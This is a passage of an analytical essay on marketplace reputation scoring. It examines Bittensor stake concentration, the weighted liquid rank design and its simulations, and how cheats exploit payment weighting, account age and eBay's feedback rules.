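Bittensor's *Validating* gives a minimum stake for validators of about 1,000 TAO, or the equivalent in the subnet's own token. That was around $345,000 at the price Maymin reports. The rule of thumb for competitive returns is at least 20,000 TAO, or nearly $7 million. Validators can raise some of this from other holders, who stake their TAO behind a validator in return for a share of its earnings. When the network calculates a validator's weight in a subnet, TAO counts at only 0.18 of its value, while the subnet's own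 token counts in full.

The network pays validators for agreeing with one another, which gives them a reason to copy each other's scores. According to Bittensor, validators who submitted the median of other validators' published scores used to earn more per TAO than those who evaluated the miners themselves. Subnets can now keep new scores encrypted for a time, so that copiers can see only old ones. This doesn't help where the ranking of miners hardly changes, because copying old scores then works about as well as copying new ones.

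In Bittensor, a few wallets hold most of the stake. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed daily records of 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. The Gini coefficient for stake, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when a few have nearly everything, averaged 0.98.

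These figures include miners, whose stake isn't used in the scoring formula. Among validators alone, the top 1% held about 66% of the stake in the median subnet, which is still enough to set the cap. One party can also own several wallets, so control may be more concentrated than it appears from the number of wallets. The data end on 12 February 2025, the day before Bittensor gave each subnet its own token, so they don't describe the present system.

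Lui and Sun also found that validators' rewards closely follow their stake, with correlations of roughly 0.80 to 0.95. For miners, the correlation between stake and reward was 0.50 to 0.80, while the correlation between reward and the trust that validators placed in them was only 0.10 to 0.30. They conclude that the network rewards wealth more than quality. This follows directly from the formula for validators, but is less clear for miners, because the formula has no term for a miner's stake. Miners' stake and reward may be correlated because successful miners leave more of their earnings staked.

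As a remedy, Lui and Sun propose ignoring any stake above the 88th percentile. They calculate that this would raise the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. The calculation assumes that holders keep the same wallets, but a large holder could get around the cap by dividing the stake among more of them. The minimum stake and the limited number of validator places would make this harder.

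### Averaging, rounding and rescaling

The 2019 marketplace version has four optional adjustments, applied in a fixed order. The first averages repeated ratings between the same two accounts. When payments alone serve as ratings, it averages the amounts, so ten $40 purchases in a day count as one $40 purchase, while a single $400 purchase counts in full. This limits the effect of a fake customer who buys from the same seller all day, but it also removes nine-tenths of the contribution of a loyal customer who makes the same ten purchases. A fake customer can avoid the limit by buying once a day for ten days or by using ten accounts. Kolonin and colleagues left tests of this setting to future work too.

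The next adjustment divides each payment by a constant P, called precision, and rounds the result. If P is $10, a purchase of $4 becomes 0, and purchases of $6 and $14 both become 1. Someone who spends $96 in one purchase gets a weight of 10, but someone who spends it in sixteen purchases of $6 gets 16. With P at one cent, as in most of the 2019 tests, rounding alone has almost no effect.

The system takes the logarithm after rounding. In 2018, Kolonin and colleagues found that payments on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, varied so widely that the resulting reputations made no sense, so they switched to a logarithmic scale. Their first formula divided log10 of each payment by log10 of the largest. If the amounts are in dollars and the largest is $10,000, then $100 becomes 0.5, $1 becomes 0 and one cent becomes −0.5, so a very small payment would count as a complaint. The 2019 version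 uses log10(1 + value), which is never negative for a purchase.

In both versions, splitting a payment changes the result. On a linear scale, one purchase of $100 and a hundred purchases of $1 count equally. With log10(1 + value), the single purchase counts as log10(101) = 2.0, and the hundred purchases count as 100 × log10(2) = 30.1. The table shows how the other adjustments affect this when payments are used alone and buyers have equal reputations.

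| Adjustment | One purchase of $100 | A hundred purchases of $1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Logarithm | 2.0 | 30.1 |
| Rounding to cents, then logarithm | 4.0 | 200.4 |
| Averaging within the pair, then logarithm | 2.0 | 0.3 |

With the logarithm alone, splitting a $100 purchase into a hundred $1 purchases gives the ratings fifteen times as much total weight, or fifty times as much if the scheme first converts dollars to cents. The choice of currency unit should not affect this ratio, and on a linear scale it doesn't. Averaging the weights for each pair of buyer and seller makes splitting a disadvantage, but only if the purchases come from one account. A hundred accounts that each spend $1 bring the total weight back to 30.1.

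The cheats in the 2019 simulation made many small purchases, which probably explains why the team had to turn the logarithm off. Taking the logarithm of each seller's total, rather than of each purchase, removes the reward for splitting purchases. Lui and Sun tried log(1 + stake) on Bittensor and found that it made a majority only two to three times as hard to assemble, compared with about twenty times for their cap. A wallet owner could presumably defeat this logarithm too, by splitting the stake across several wallets.

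Partial refunds cause a less obvious problem. The 2019 version treats a refund as a negative payment, −log10(1 + value), so a full refund exactly cancels the purchase. But if a customer pays $100 and gets $50 back, the purchase counts as 2.00 and the refund as −1.71, which leaves 0.30. A $50 purchase would have counted as 1.71. Sellers who give partial refunds to unhappy customers would therefore lose most of the credit for the sale.

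The last adjustment is downrating, which turns the lowest ratings negative. A rating F becomes (F − 0.25)/0.25 if it is below 0.25 and (F − 0.25)/0.75 otherwise. On the five-step scale, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 become −1, 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. A rating of 0.25, which Kolonin and colleagues labelled "satisfactory", therefore adds nothing. A customer who paid $100 and gave the lowest rating now cancels an equally reputable customer who paid $100 and gave the highest. A dishonest rival can cancel high ratings in the same way.

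The printed formula also mistakenly uses the default rating F_d in place of the buyer's own rating, so a programmer who copied it would give every buyer the same opinion.

### Separate scores for quality, timeliness and type of service

A single score hides differences that some buyers care about. Where a market following the 2018 design keeps a separate result D_ik for each aspect k of a service, it combines them with blending weights H_k:

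D_i = Σ_k (H_k × D_ik) / Σ_k H_k

Suppose one translator scores 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for timeliness, and another scores 0.6 and 0.8. If quality has three times the weight of timeliness, the first translator leads by 0.78 to 0.65. If timeliness has three times the weight, the second leads by 0.75 to 0.53. The same weights apply to the whole system, so a buyer who needs a contract translated tonight sees the same ranking as one who can wait a month, unless the market also publishes the separate scores. Buyers must also be willing to fill in several ratings instead of one, because the system uses the default rating wherever they don't.

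Separate scores for each category of work are particularly useful when ratings are also weighted by payment. Suppose all customers have a reputation of 1. A pizzeria with twenty perfect ratings on $15 orders has a total of 300, while a legal translator with five ratings of 0.5 on $400 jobs has a total of 1,000. On a common scale, the pizzeria gets 0.3 and the mediocre translator gets 1.0, although customers don't choose between the two. In their second 2019 study, Kolonin and colleagues found that scores reflected the quality of honest sellers only within individual categories, and only when there were more than three sellers to compare.

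The 2018 formulas for categories still weight each rating by the rater's overall reputation, so someone who earned a high score by delivering pizza has as much influence when he rates stock predictions. The scheme could use his score in stock prediction instead, but most raters would have no record there and get the default score.

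## Tests in simulated markets and on a social network

Kolonin and colleagues tested weighted liquid rank mainly in simulated markets, where the programmers decide who cheats and so can count exactly what honest buyers lose. In 2019 they posted two papers that simulate ratings weighted by payment, *A Reputation System for Marketplaces* in February and *A Reputation System for Multi-Agent Marketplaces* in May. In a study posted in 2022, they added a market where most participants both buy and sell. They also compared scores from two real networks with lists of suspected and respected accounts.

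### Loss to scam and profit from scam

Loss to scam is the share of honest buyers' spending that goes to dishonest sellers. Profit from scam is the dishonest sellers' income from honest buyers divided by what the dishonest side spends on fake purchases. Suppose honest buyers spend $10,000, of which $110 goes to dishonest sellers, and the dishonest side spends $1,250 on fake purchases. Loss to scam is then 1.1% and profit from scam is 8.8%.

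The cheats made a profit of 8.8% on $1,250 that they had paid to themselves. If the market takes a 1% commission on every sale, they pay less than $14 in fees and keep about $96. At 10%, the fees come to $136 and the fraud loses money. In their liquid democracy paper, Kolonin and colleagues advise using the profit figure only to compare one scheme with another, because a cheat may not have to spend the full price of a product to get a fake rating.

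Profit from scam also equals loss to scam multiplied by the ratio of honest to dishonest spending. If the cheats spend less and still take $110, profit from scam rises although no buyer is worse off. Loss to scam therefore better measures how well a scheme protects buyers.

### A market where one participant in five cheats

The main February simulation had 1,000 participants trading for six months, with nine buyers for each seller. Kolonin and colleagues took that ratio from figures for 16 online marketplaces, including Amazon. One participant in five was dishonest. Dishonest buyers traded ten times as often as honest ones, bought only from dishonest sellers and always gave the top rating. An honest purchase cost 10 times as much as a fake one in the market the team called unhealthy, 20 times as much in the semi-healthy market and 100 times as much in the healthy market.

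Honest buyers chose sellers at random. They rated honest sellers between 0.25 and 1, rated cheats 0, and never went back to a seller who had cheated them. When they used the scores, they also ignored any seller scoring below 0.4. The table shows the loss to scam, with the default score and the conservatism both set to 0.5.

| Honest payment compared with a fake one | No scores | Ratings alone | Payments alone | Ratings weighted by payment |
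|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 20 times | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| 100 times | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Simple arithmetic explains most of this. Suppose a fifth of the 900 buyers and a fifth of the 100 sellers are dishonest. While each honest buyer makes one purchase, the 180 dishonest buyers make 1,800 in total, which gives each of the 20 dishonest sellers 90 top ratings. The 720 honest buyers give each of the 80 honest sellers about nine ratings, worth 0.625 on average, for a total of 5.6. By ratings alone, a dishonest seller's total is sixteen times an honest seller's. Dishonest sellers did score higher in the simulation, averaging 1.00 against 0.09 for honest sellers.

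Weighting by payment multiplies the honest seller's 5.6 by the ratio of honest payments to the cheat's, which was 10, 20 or 100, so he should overtake the cheat at a ratio of about sixteen. The team also computed scores while buyers ignored them, and these fit the estimate, with cheats scoring higher at a ratio of 10 and honest sellers scoring higher at 20.

The February results mostly show whether the cheats spent enough money. At a ratio of 20, they could have caught up by spending about 25% more on fake purchases, but their behavior was fixed in the simulation. The raters' own reputations made no difference, because nobody rated the buyers and all their ratings had the same weight.

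Payments alone worked badly even in the healthy market because a victim's payment raises the cheat's score. At a ratio of 100, one cheated customer raises it as much as a hundred fake purchases. If the payment is multiplied by the victim's rating of 0, it adds nothing to the score. Kolonin and colleagues conclude that payments alone are almost as good as ratings weighted by payment, which is hard to reconcile with the respective losses of 0.9% and 0.1%.

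The upside-down scores did no harm, probably because every honest buyer met every cheat once, in which case no scores could have made things worse. An honest buyer never returns to a cheat, so with 20 cheats in the market he can lose at most 20 payments. If those 20 payments are 1.1% of his purchases, he makes about 1,800 purchases in six months, or ten a day.

Few people shop like that. Someone who buys once at random in the same market has a 20% chance of choosing a cheat, and learns from the experience too late to avoid the loss. In a market of occasional buyers, good scores could help far more than in this simulation, and bad ones could do far more damage.

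Bad scores harm buyers who trust them by sending them to the cheats at the top of the ranking, so these buyers do worse than if they had chosen blindly. The team warns that a very unhealthy market may be safer with no reputation system. In a later experiment, Kolonin and colleagues found that unweighted ratings did increase honest buyers' losses. An operator would therefore need to know how much of the trade is fake before deciding whether to publish scores, and finding that out would already solve much of the market's problem.

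### Which settings worked

In the semi-healthy market, the team also varied the default score R_d, the conservatism C and the decayed score R_c. These are the results with ratings weighted by payment.

| R_d | C | R_c | Loss to scam | Average score, honest | Average score, dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7% | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4% | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6% | 0.80 | 0.16 |
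| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4% | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.1% | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9% | 0.92 | 0.32 |

Kolonin and colleagues recommend a default of 0.9 and a conservatism of 0.1. But a default of 0.1 with a conservatism of 0.5 gave the same loss and was better for honest sellers, and they label that combination the best in the caption to their results.

Some of the differences between settings may be due to chance. With the conservatism at 0.5 and R_c at 0, the loss was 0.4% at a default score of 0.1, 0.7% at 0.5 and 0.6% at 0.9. One would expect the loss to move in a consistent direction as the default rises, so either the market has tipping points or chance explains part of the difference. Repeating each setting with different random numbers would distinguish these explanations. The published tables give one figure for each setting and no margin of error, so they are weak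 evidence for preferring one default to another.

The pair of settings that the text recommends would be risky in most real markets, because the scores of idle accounts decay faster when conservatism is low. At a conservatism of 0.1, one day without a rating takes even a perfect score, before the final rescaling, below the 0.4 that buyers require. This hardly affected the simulated sellers, because they always had customers.

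The simulation was also a poor test of the default score. Nobody joined or left the market, so no cheat could drop a ruined account and start again at the default of 0.9. The team listed arrivals and departures among its planned additions.

A short memory has some independent support. In *On the Simulation of Global Reputation Systems*, Schlosser, Voss and Brückner (2006) tested several scoring methods against different kinds of hostile participants, including EigenTrust and Sporas, an older scheme that also weights each rating by the rater's reputation. They found that even a score consisting only of the latest rating, the extreme case of C = 0, works. All their participants offered one another the same kind of service, so their market was quite unlike a shop with nine buyers to each seller.

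With all three settings as in the first row of the table, honest sellers' scores averaged 0.94 when buyers ignored the scores and 0.78 when buyers relied on them. Kolonin and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to missing complaints, since buyers who avoid cheats don't report them. But the cheats' average also fell, from 0.38 to 0.16, so the scores became more accurate for cheats and less accurate for honest sellers.

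A likelier explanation is that an honest seller whose score falls below 0.4 loses his customers, gets no more ratings and drops towards zero. The last row of the table fits this. With R_c at 0.5, excluded sellers drift back above the threshold and the honest average recovers to 0.92, but the cheats also return and the loss rises to 0.9%.

Three of the optional settings had large effects:

- **Logarithms of payments.** These put the cheats back on top, even in the healthy market, and the loss returned to 1.1%. A logarithmic scale favours the cheats' many small purchases. When Kolonin and colleagues adopted logarithms in 2018, they were looking for a plausible spread of scores and didn't measure losses to fraud.
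- **Full-range normalisation.** When the team turned this off in the healthy market, the loss was again 1.1%, although the scores put nearly everyone in the right order. Honest sellers averaged 1.00 and cheats 0.92, so both were well above the 0.4 that buyers required. A nearly perfect correlation between scores and honesty is no protection if buyers use a cut-off and everyone passes it.
- **Downrating.** Turning the lowest ratings negative cut the loss in the semi-healthy market to 0.1%, the best result there. However, the correlation between scores and honesty, which averaged 0.93 over the six months, was only 0.31 at the end. The team suspects that cheats who dropped out of sight stopped collecting complaints and kept reappearing above the threshold. A longer run might have shown a much larger loss.

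### How buyers choose

The same scores can have different effects depending on how buyers use them. Suppose three sellers have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. If every buyer chooses the top seller, the first gets all the trade. If buyers choose in proportion to score, the sellers get a half, a third and a sixth of the trade. If buyers choose at random among sellers with scores above 0.4, the first two get half each.

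When every buyer chooses the seller with the highest score, an early lead can reinforce itself, as it did in the EigenTrust simulation with twenty honest users. The sum form of weighted liquid rank makes this worse because it rewards sales volume, while the scores of sellers without customers drift towards the decayed score. Buyers may then never learn whether the second-ranked seller was better.

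Choosing sellers in proportion to their scores gives lower-scoring sellers some trade, so buyers continue to learn about them. But it also means that some buyers knowingly choose a worse seller, and it helps anyone with many accounts. If an honest seller has a score of 0.9 and a cheat has eighteen accounts at 0.05 each, the cheat's scores also add up to 0.9, and he gets half the trade. Excluding low scores first would prevent this particular trick.

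In the study posted in 2022, Kolonin and colleagues compared the top-seller rule with the proportional one. They simulated a thousand participants trading ten kinds of goods for six months, with 90% of them both buying and selling, as companies that trade software might. They measured satisfaction, which they call utility, by the average rating buyers gave their purchases. Among honest buyers, it was 0.76 when they took the top seller and 0.89 when they chose in proportion to score. Inequity was 0.43 under the top-seller rule and 0.26 under the proportional one. Both differences were statistically significant at the 99% level.

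This comparison is particularly important because it involves actual rater weighting. When sellers also buy, a participant's record as a seller determines how much his ratings of others count. The team tried a market in February where everyone both bought and sold, but published no separate figures for it.

The overlap experiment compares two ways of using the scores. It doesn't show that rater weighting helps, because both groups of buyers used scores with rater weighting and the team reports no run without it. The team also doesn't report the loss to scam under either rule, so buyers who chose in proportion to score may have been happier on average but still lost more to cheats. Honest trade in these simulations was at least fifty times as large as fake trade, a higher ratio than in the healthiest market of February 2019.

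Overlap may have made the top-seller rule worse, because an early leader who gets all the sales also gains weight as a rater, and his luck then affects other sellers' scores. The team simulated a market without overlap, where the correlation between scores and the quality of goods averaged 0.95 within each category. They give no satisfaction figures for that market, so the proportional rule's advantage may not carry over to an ordinary shop.

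The inequity figures are Gini coefficients of each participant's trade divided by the quality of his goods. A seller with quality 0.9 and $900 of trade therefore counts as equal to one with quality 0.3 and $300. This is a reasonable definition of fairness, but the printed formula divides by the reputation score instead of the quality. If the program does the same, the measure can't detect an excellent seller whom the scheme has wrongly given a low score, since his low trade matches his low score. The proportional rule would also do well almost automatically, because it distributes sales in proportion to that score.

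A shopper who sees one plumber with a reputation score of 0.9 and another with 0.6 has little reason to choose the second for the good of the market. The team suggests getting real shoppers to spread their purchases by offering discounts at businesses ranked below the top, but doesn't say who would pay for the discounts.

### Scores on Steemit and Ethereum

Kolonin and colleagues first computed scores for Steemit members in 2018. They left out payments and could check the results only against the members' histories. They also tried Facebook and Google+, and describe the scores there as reliable when people interacted a lot on their own pages and unreliable when they mostly used groups. They withheld those results for privacy reasons.

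A later check on Steemit also included payments. Kolonin compared the scores with blacklists that administrators and volunteers maintained, and with a list of "whales", his term for well-known public members. Every account started with a score of 0.5. He plotted the scores of five blacklisted accounts and five whales, all chosen at random, over three months. The blacklisted accounts lost their reputation quickly, while the whales kept theirs or lost it slowly.

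Ten accounts could in principle be enough to show that the scores are related to the lists. If they were unrelated, the chance that all five whales would score above all five blacklisted accounts would be 1 in 252. But Kolonin describes only a general tendency in the curves and gives no accuracy figure for the ten accounts or for the full lists. Judging the scores' accuracy would require knowing how many blacklisted members had high scores and how many respectable ones had low scores.

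Differences in activity might also be a simpler explanation for the pattern. Famous members attract votes and comments every day, which helps keep their scores up. People may stop interacting with a blacklisted account, or its owner may abandon it, and then its score decays whether or not the owner did anything wrong. A count of recent activity might separate the two groups just as well. A fairer test would compare dishonest members with equally active honest ones, using only data from before anyone blacklisted the dishonest ones.

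Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues ran a similar check on Ethereum, where the only available data were payments. *Репутационная система для онлайн-сообществ* (2018), a Russian version of their design paper with additional results, describes the check. They assigned an expected score of 0 to addresses from a public database of scams and 1 to addresses that a blockchain directory listed as reputable. The expected scores correlated positively with the computed ones under every setting they tried, but they published no values and called the results very preliminary. The reputable addresses are probably also busy ones, so the objection about activity applies here too.

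### Cheats who adapt

The cheats in these simulations are easy to defend against because they don't sell honestly for a month to build trust, spend more when their scores fall, or attack an honest rival. In one later experiment they changed accounts, but on a fixed schedule. The February buyers also knew at once that they had been cheated, whereas a real buyer may wait two weeks for a parcel that never comes.

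In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) tested five other reputation systems and showed that sellers who plan can do much better. They simulated 1,000 days of trade between 100 buyers and three groups of 250 sellers. One group was honest, one cheated at random on half of its sales, and one followed a plan. Complaints took 14 days to arrive. All buyers reported truthfully, so the cheating sellers could not rely on fake ratings.

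In four of the five systems, sellers who cheated at random earned less than honest sellers. Sellers who ran several planned attacks at once from different accounts earned between 2.9 and 68 times as much as honest sellers, depending on the system. They didn't know which system they were facing, and Kerr and Cohen didn't try to tune the attacks. In one attack, a seller behaved well for 45 days, cheated for the 15 days before complaints took effect, and then opened a new account. In another, he cheated from one new account after another. This earned more than honest selling in all five systems, which suggests that giving new accounts a high default score is risky.

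Some attackers were honest on small sales and cheated on large ones. They made more profit than honest sellers in four of the five systems. In the fifth, Basic Trunits, the reputation a seller gains or loses is proportional to the value of the sale, and these attackers made only 35% of an honest seller's profit. Weighted liquid rank was not one of the five, but it should help against this tactic because it follows the same principle by weighting ratings by payment.

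Kerr and Cohen wrote their attacks by hand. In *Identifying Vulnerabilities in Trust and Reputation Systems*, Güneş, Tran-Thanh and Norman (2019) used a program to search for attacks. Their markets had 20 sellers and 20 raters, and the attacker controlled two of the raters. The program tried 1% of the possible combinations of false ratings and kept the one that raised the attacker's rank the most. Across 3,000 simulated markets, the attacker gained at least two places on average against every system. The most effective attacks usually combined praise and slander and spread the false ratings over several sellers.

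EigenTrust was one of the two most vulnerable systems, and several of the sophisticated systems did worse than a plain average. This counts against the idea that weighting raters by reputation gives protection in itself. The comparison may make EigenTrust look weaker than it is, though, because Güneş and colleagues don't mention the trusted users whom its designers rely on to limit collusion.

The program could see every rating and test its ideas on the exact formula. Many real attackers can't, but weighted liquid rank would allow it by design, because Kolonin and colleagues want all ratings and scores to be public so that anyone can audit them. Their code is public too, so a cheat could rehearse an attack on his own computer before spending any money. Simulations can now also include more inventive traders. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) presents a framework for studying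 trust in online markets where the traders are language models, and a similar set-up could test weighted liquid rank against opponents that look for weaknesses themselves.

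## Giving weight to buyers whom nobody rates

In the main simulation of February 2019, the raters' reputations made no difference, because nobody rated the buyers. Kolonin and colleagues acknowledge in their liquid democracy paper that the idea behind PageRank can't be applied to a market where the buyers don't also sell.

### Nine buyers to every seller

Kolonin and colleagues judged nine buyers per seller to be the most realistic ratio, rather than calculating it as an average. They gathered figures for 16 marketplaces, ranging from Amazon to Algorithmia, a small market for algorithms, using company statements and analysts' estimates, some of which may have counted inactive buyers. They then considered how reliable each figure was and how closely the market resembled their own.

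We can't tell from a ratio of nine to one how many people both buy and sell, and in some markets many do. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) reports that about 65% of traders in its eBay data had both bought and sold at least once, and half had done each at least five times. A scheme could weight these buyers' ratings by their records as sellers, although an excellent seller may still review rivals unfairly.

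Without overlap, every buyer has the default score R_d. In the ratio form, R_d appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. In the sum form, R_d multiplies every seller's total and cancels out when the scheme divides by the largest total.

A careless implementation can make unrated buyers lose weight over time. Kolonin and colleagues describe the stored list of scores as covering every participant known by the end of a period. If a programmer includes buyers in that list, the rule for inactive accounts applies to them, since they never receive ratings. With R_d and C at 0.5 and R_c at 0, a buyer's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.004 in a week. A fake account opened today would then count 128 times as much as a real customer who joined a week ago. Znidar and Kolonin's 2026 version avoids this because the scores of inactive accounts gradually return to the default.

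### Time and money in place of a reputation

In their liquid democracy paper, Kolonin and colleagues replace the missing reputation with either the buyer's time on the market or the buyer's total spending there. The longer the time or the higher the spending, the more influence the buyer has on a seller's score. Both versions still weight each rating by the price of the purchase.

Kolonin and colleagues give no formula for either measure. The natural reading is that the buyer's days or dollars replace R_j(t−1). The days could be counted from registration or from the first purchase, and they could include time when the buyer is away. If the weight is proportional to days, a buyer with 180 days of history counts 18 times as much as one with 10 days. If the weight is log10(1 + days), the same buyer counts only 2.2 times as much.

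The spending version weights each rating by the price of the purchase times the buyer's total spending, which penalises a cheat who spreads his money over many accounts. Suppose he makes $1,000 of fake purchases from one account, and the total includes the purchases being rated. The combined weight of his ratings is 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000. If he uses ten accounts that spend $100 each, the combined weight is only 10 × 100 × 100 = 100,000. Weighting by payment alone would give him the same weight in both cases.

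The same arithmetic favours rich buyers, since someone who spends ten times as much has a hundred times the influence. Weighting buyers by the age of their accounts doesn't favour the rich, but it also doesn't discourage cheats from opening many accounts, because a thousand accounts age as quickly as one.

### Cheats who change accounts on a schedule

Kolonin and colleagues tested both measures in a market where payment weighting should have done little to separate honest from dishonest participants, because both groups traded equally often and at the same prices. The main run covered half a year and had 1,000 participants, 90% of them buyers. Five percent of buyers and 5% of sellers were dishonest. They cheated in campaigns, and at the end of each one they all dropped their accounts and returned under new names.

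The table shows the loss to scam, the share of honest buyers' spending that went to cheats.

| Length of campaign | No scores | Ratings alone | Weighted by payment | Payment and time | Payment and total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 4.4% | 4.7% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 30 days | 3.9% | 4.7% | 3.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 92 days | 3.0% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| 182 days | 2.4% | 2.7% | 2.3% | 1.4% | 2.2% |

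Buyers who chose sellers at random and never learned would lose about 5%, because one seller in twenty was a cheat. Honest buyers in the simulation never went back to a seller who had cheated them, which halved their losses over a long campaign. In short campaigns this didn't help, because the cheats soon had new names.

Ratings alone made things worse because dishonest buyers always gave top ratings, while honest buyers sometimes didn't. Suppose dishonest buyers bought only from dishonest sellers, as in the February simulation. The 5 dishonest sellers then had 45 dishonest buyers and the 95 honest sellers had 855 honest buyers. Both groups had nine buyers per seller, so the more generous ratings put the dishonest sellers ahead.

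Time weighting breaks this tie when campaigns are short. With 10-day campaigns, a fake account is about five days old on average, while an honest buyer's account is 91 days old halfway through the simulation. The nine fake buyers behind each dishonest seller then together count about half as much as one honest buyer. Weighting by spending has a similar effect, because an account that lasts ten days has little time to spend much.

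With 182-day campaigns this advantage should vanish, because the fake accounts last as long as the simulation. Spending weights indeed made almost no difference there, with a loss of 2.2% against 2.3%. Time weights still reduced the loss to 1.4%, which is puzzling. Perhaps some campaigns started late, which would make the fake accounts younger. But those accounts would also have spent less, so spending weights should have helped more than they did. Kolonin and colleagues also don't explain why payment weighting cut the loss by a third in the 10-day case, even though fake and honest purchases cost the same. They give one figure per setting with no margin of error, although markets of 100 and 10,000 participants produced nearly the same results.

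A bigger problem is that these cheats threw away their most valuable accounts, the fake buyers. A dishonest seller needs a new name because his victims have rated him, but nobody rates his fake buyers. Unless the market finds and bans them, he can keep them for years and replace only the seller account. The fake buyers would then be as old as the honest ones, and the time weights would cancel out. That would leave ratings weighted only by payment, and the loss in the 10-day case would be 3.0% rather than 0.2%.

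### Old accounts and large budgets

If an account's age is counted from registration, a cheat can cheaply prepare old accounts in advance. At 12 cents per confirmation, a hundred accounts cost $12, and the cheat then only has to wait. Someone in a hurry could buy accounts that are already old. a16z's *A Novel Framework for Reputation-Based Systems* illustrates the general problem with a charity that gives a digital token to anyone who has done 500 hours of community service. Once holders can sell the tokens, an observer can't tell who did the work, and even the possibility of a private sale makes a token less informative. An account's age has the same weakness because passwords are easy to hand over.

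A cheat has to spend more while waiting if only days with a purchase count. In one version of their rating method for x402, Ramji and colleagues measured the tie between a buyer and a provider by the number of separate days on which the buyer had paid. This version ranked a buyer's next new provider first for 25.5% of the buyers they tested, compared with 22.8% when they used dollars and fees. They left it out of their main comparison of attack costs because they could not put a dollar value on a day's delay. At the average fee of 1.7 cents per payment, keeping a hundred accounts active every day for half a year costs about $310 in fees, provided the payments go to the cheat's own sellers.

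Kolonin and colleagues call total spending a "proof-of-burn". In blockchain usage, burning money means sending it to an address from which nobody can retrieve it. A buyer who pays an accomplice burns only the market's commission. To spend a total of $1,000 this way, he would lose $100 in a market that takes 10%, but on x402 he could lose only 17 cents by making ten payments.

Both measures also reduce the influence of honest newcomers. Suppose ten buyers who joined three days ago are cheated and rate the seller 0, while a 182-day-old fake account rates him 1, and all eleven paid the same amount. With weights proportional to account age, the ratio form gives the seller a score of 182 / (182 + 30) = 0.86. With equal weights, he would score 0.09.

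This would matter a lot in a market like x402, where few buyers build up any history. Ramji and colleagues counted 136,646 buyers in a 90-day period, and only 3,656 of them paid anyone in the next 30 days. Some of the others may have switched to new addresses, but a scheme that weights by age would treat them as newcomers too.

Spending on x402 is also concentrated. Among the 813 buyers whose choices Ramji and colleagues tested, the top 79 accounted for 91% of the group's spending, and the largest alone for 31%. If money counted twice, as in the spending version, that one buyer would have more than half of the group's influence over sellers' scores. Even if the buyer were honest, the scores would mostly reflect its own needs.

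### Credentials from outside the market

A market can instead import information about its buyers, using the outside scores that Znidar and Kolonin blend with each participant's core score:

R_i(t) = h_1 × R_i^core(t) + Σ_k h_k × R_i^k(t)

Here R_i^k is participant i's score in outside system k, and the sum runs over all the outside systems. The blending weights, including h_1, add up to 1. An account missing from an outside system gets a default score for that system.

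Buyers whom nobody rates all keep the default core score, so any difference in their weights has to come from an outside score. In Znidar and Kolonin's example, the core score has a blending weight of 0.8 and the outside score has 0.2, and passing an identity check raises a buyer's total from 0.5 to 0.6.

Verification raises a buyer's weight only from 0.5 to 0.6. Six unverified accounts therefore have the same total weight as five verified buyers, so a cheat needs hardly any more accounts than before. To stop him, the defaults and blending weights would have to favor verified buyers much more. If a missing credential counts as 0 and the blending weights are reversed to 0.2 and 0.8, an unverified buyer has a weight of 0.1 and a verified one 0.9. The cheat then needs nine accounts to match each verified buyer, which still cost only $1.08 at 12 cents each.

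eBay's Chinese site went all the way and ignored ratings from buyers who hadn't proved their identity. In the sample that Bolton and colleagues examined, unverified buyers made 949 of 2,011 purchases, so the rule excluded nearly half of the trade. Few of those buyers would have been heard anyway. They left feedback on about 3% of their purchases, compared with 15% for verified buyers, though they may have kept quiet because their ratings didn't count.

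Ramji and colleagues object that credentials certify who someone is, not how good their service is. This objection is weaker when credentials are used to weight raters, because the aim there is to stop one person from voting a hundred times. But Znidar and Kolonin use one blended score for everything, so a seller who passes the identity check also rises from 0.5 to 0.6 before he has sold anything. A market could avoid this by showing shoppers the core score and using the blended one only to weight ratings. If the buyers are programs, someone would also have to decide whether a person who runs a thousand of them gets one vote or a thousand. Verification also doesn't prevent a buyer from taking money for a good review.

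### Letting sellers rate their buyers

The most direct remedy is to have sellers rate buyers, which gives every buyer a score and lets reputation pass between the two sides again. eBay did this for years, with discouraging results.

Bolton and colleagues studied about 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007. Roughly 70% of buyers and 70% of sellers left feedback. If they had decided independently, both would have left feedback in 49% of transactions, but both did in 64%. Sellers often waited for the buyer to go first. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second, but only 0.35 when the buyer did. Sellers seem to have been responding to the buyer's rating more than judging the buyer's conduct.

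Sellers retaliated against buyers who complained. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018), in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, looked at sales of electronics on eBay. When a buyer left a negative or neutral rating, the seller gave the buyer a negative or neutral rating in 37% of cases. After a positive rating, sellers did this in 0.04% of cases.

In May 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers anything but positive ratings. eBay's *Upcoming Changes to Feedback* (2008) explains that buyers had been afraid to report honestly, and that those who received negative ratings bought less afterwards. Hui and colleagues found that negative ratings of sellers then fell by 50%, although they had become safer to give, and that disputes fell by 17%. They attribute between 49% and 77% of the improvement to bad sellers leaving or losing business. However, eBay changed other rules that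 month, including making buyers wait seven days before leaving a negative rating for some established sellers. The wait could explain part of the drop in negative ratings, but it less easily explains the drop in disputes.

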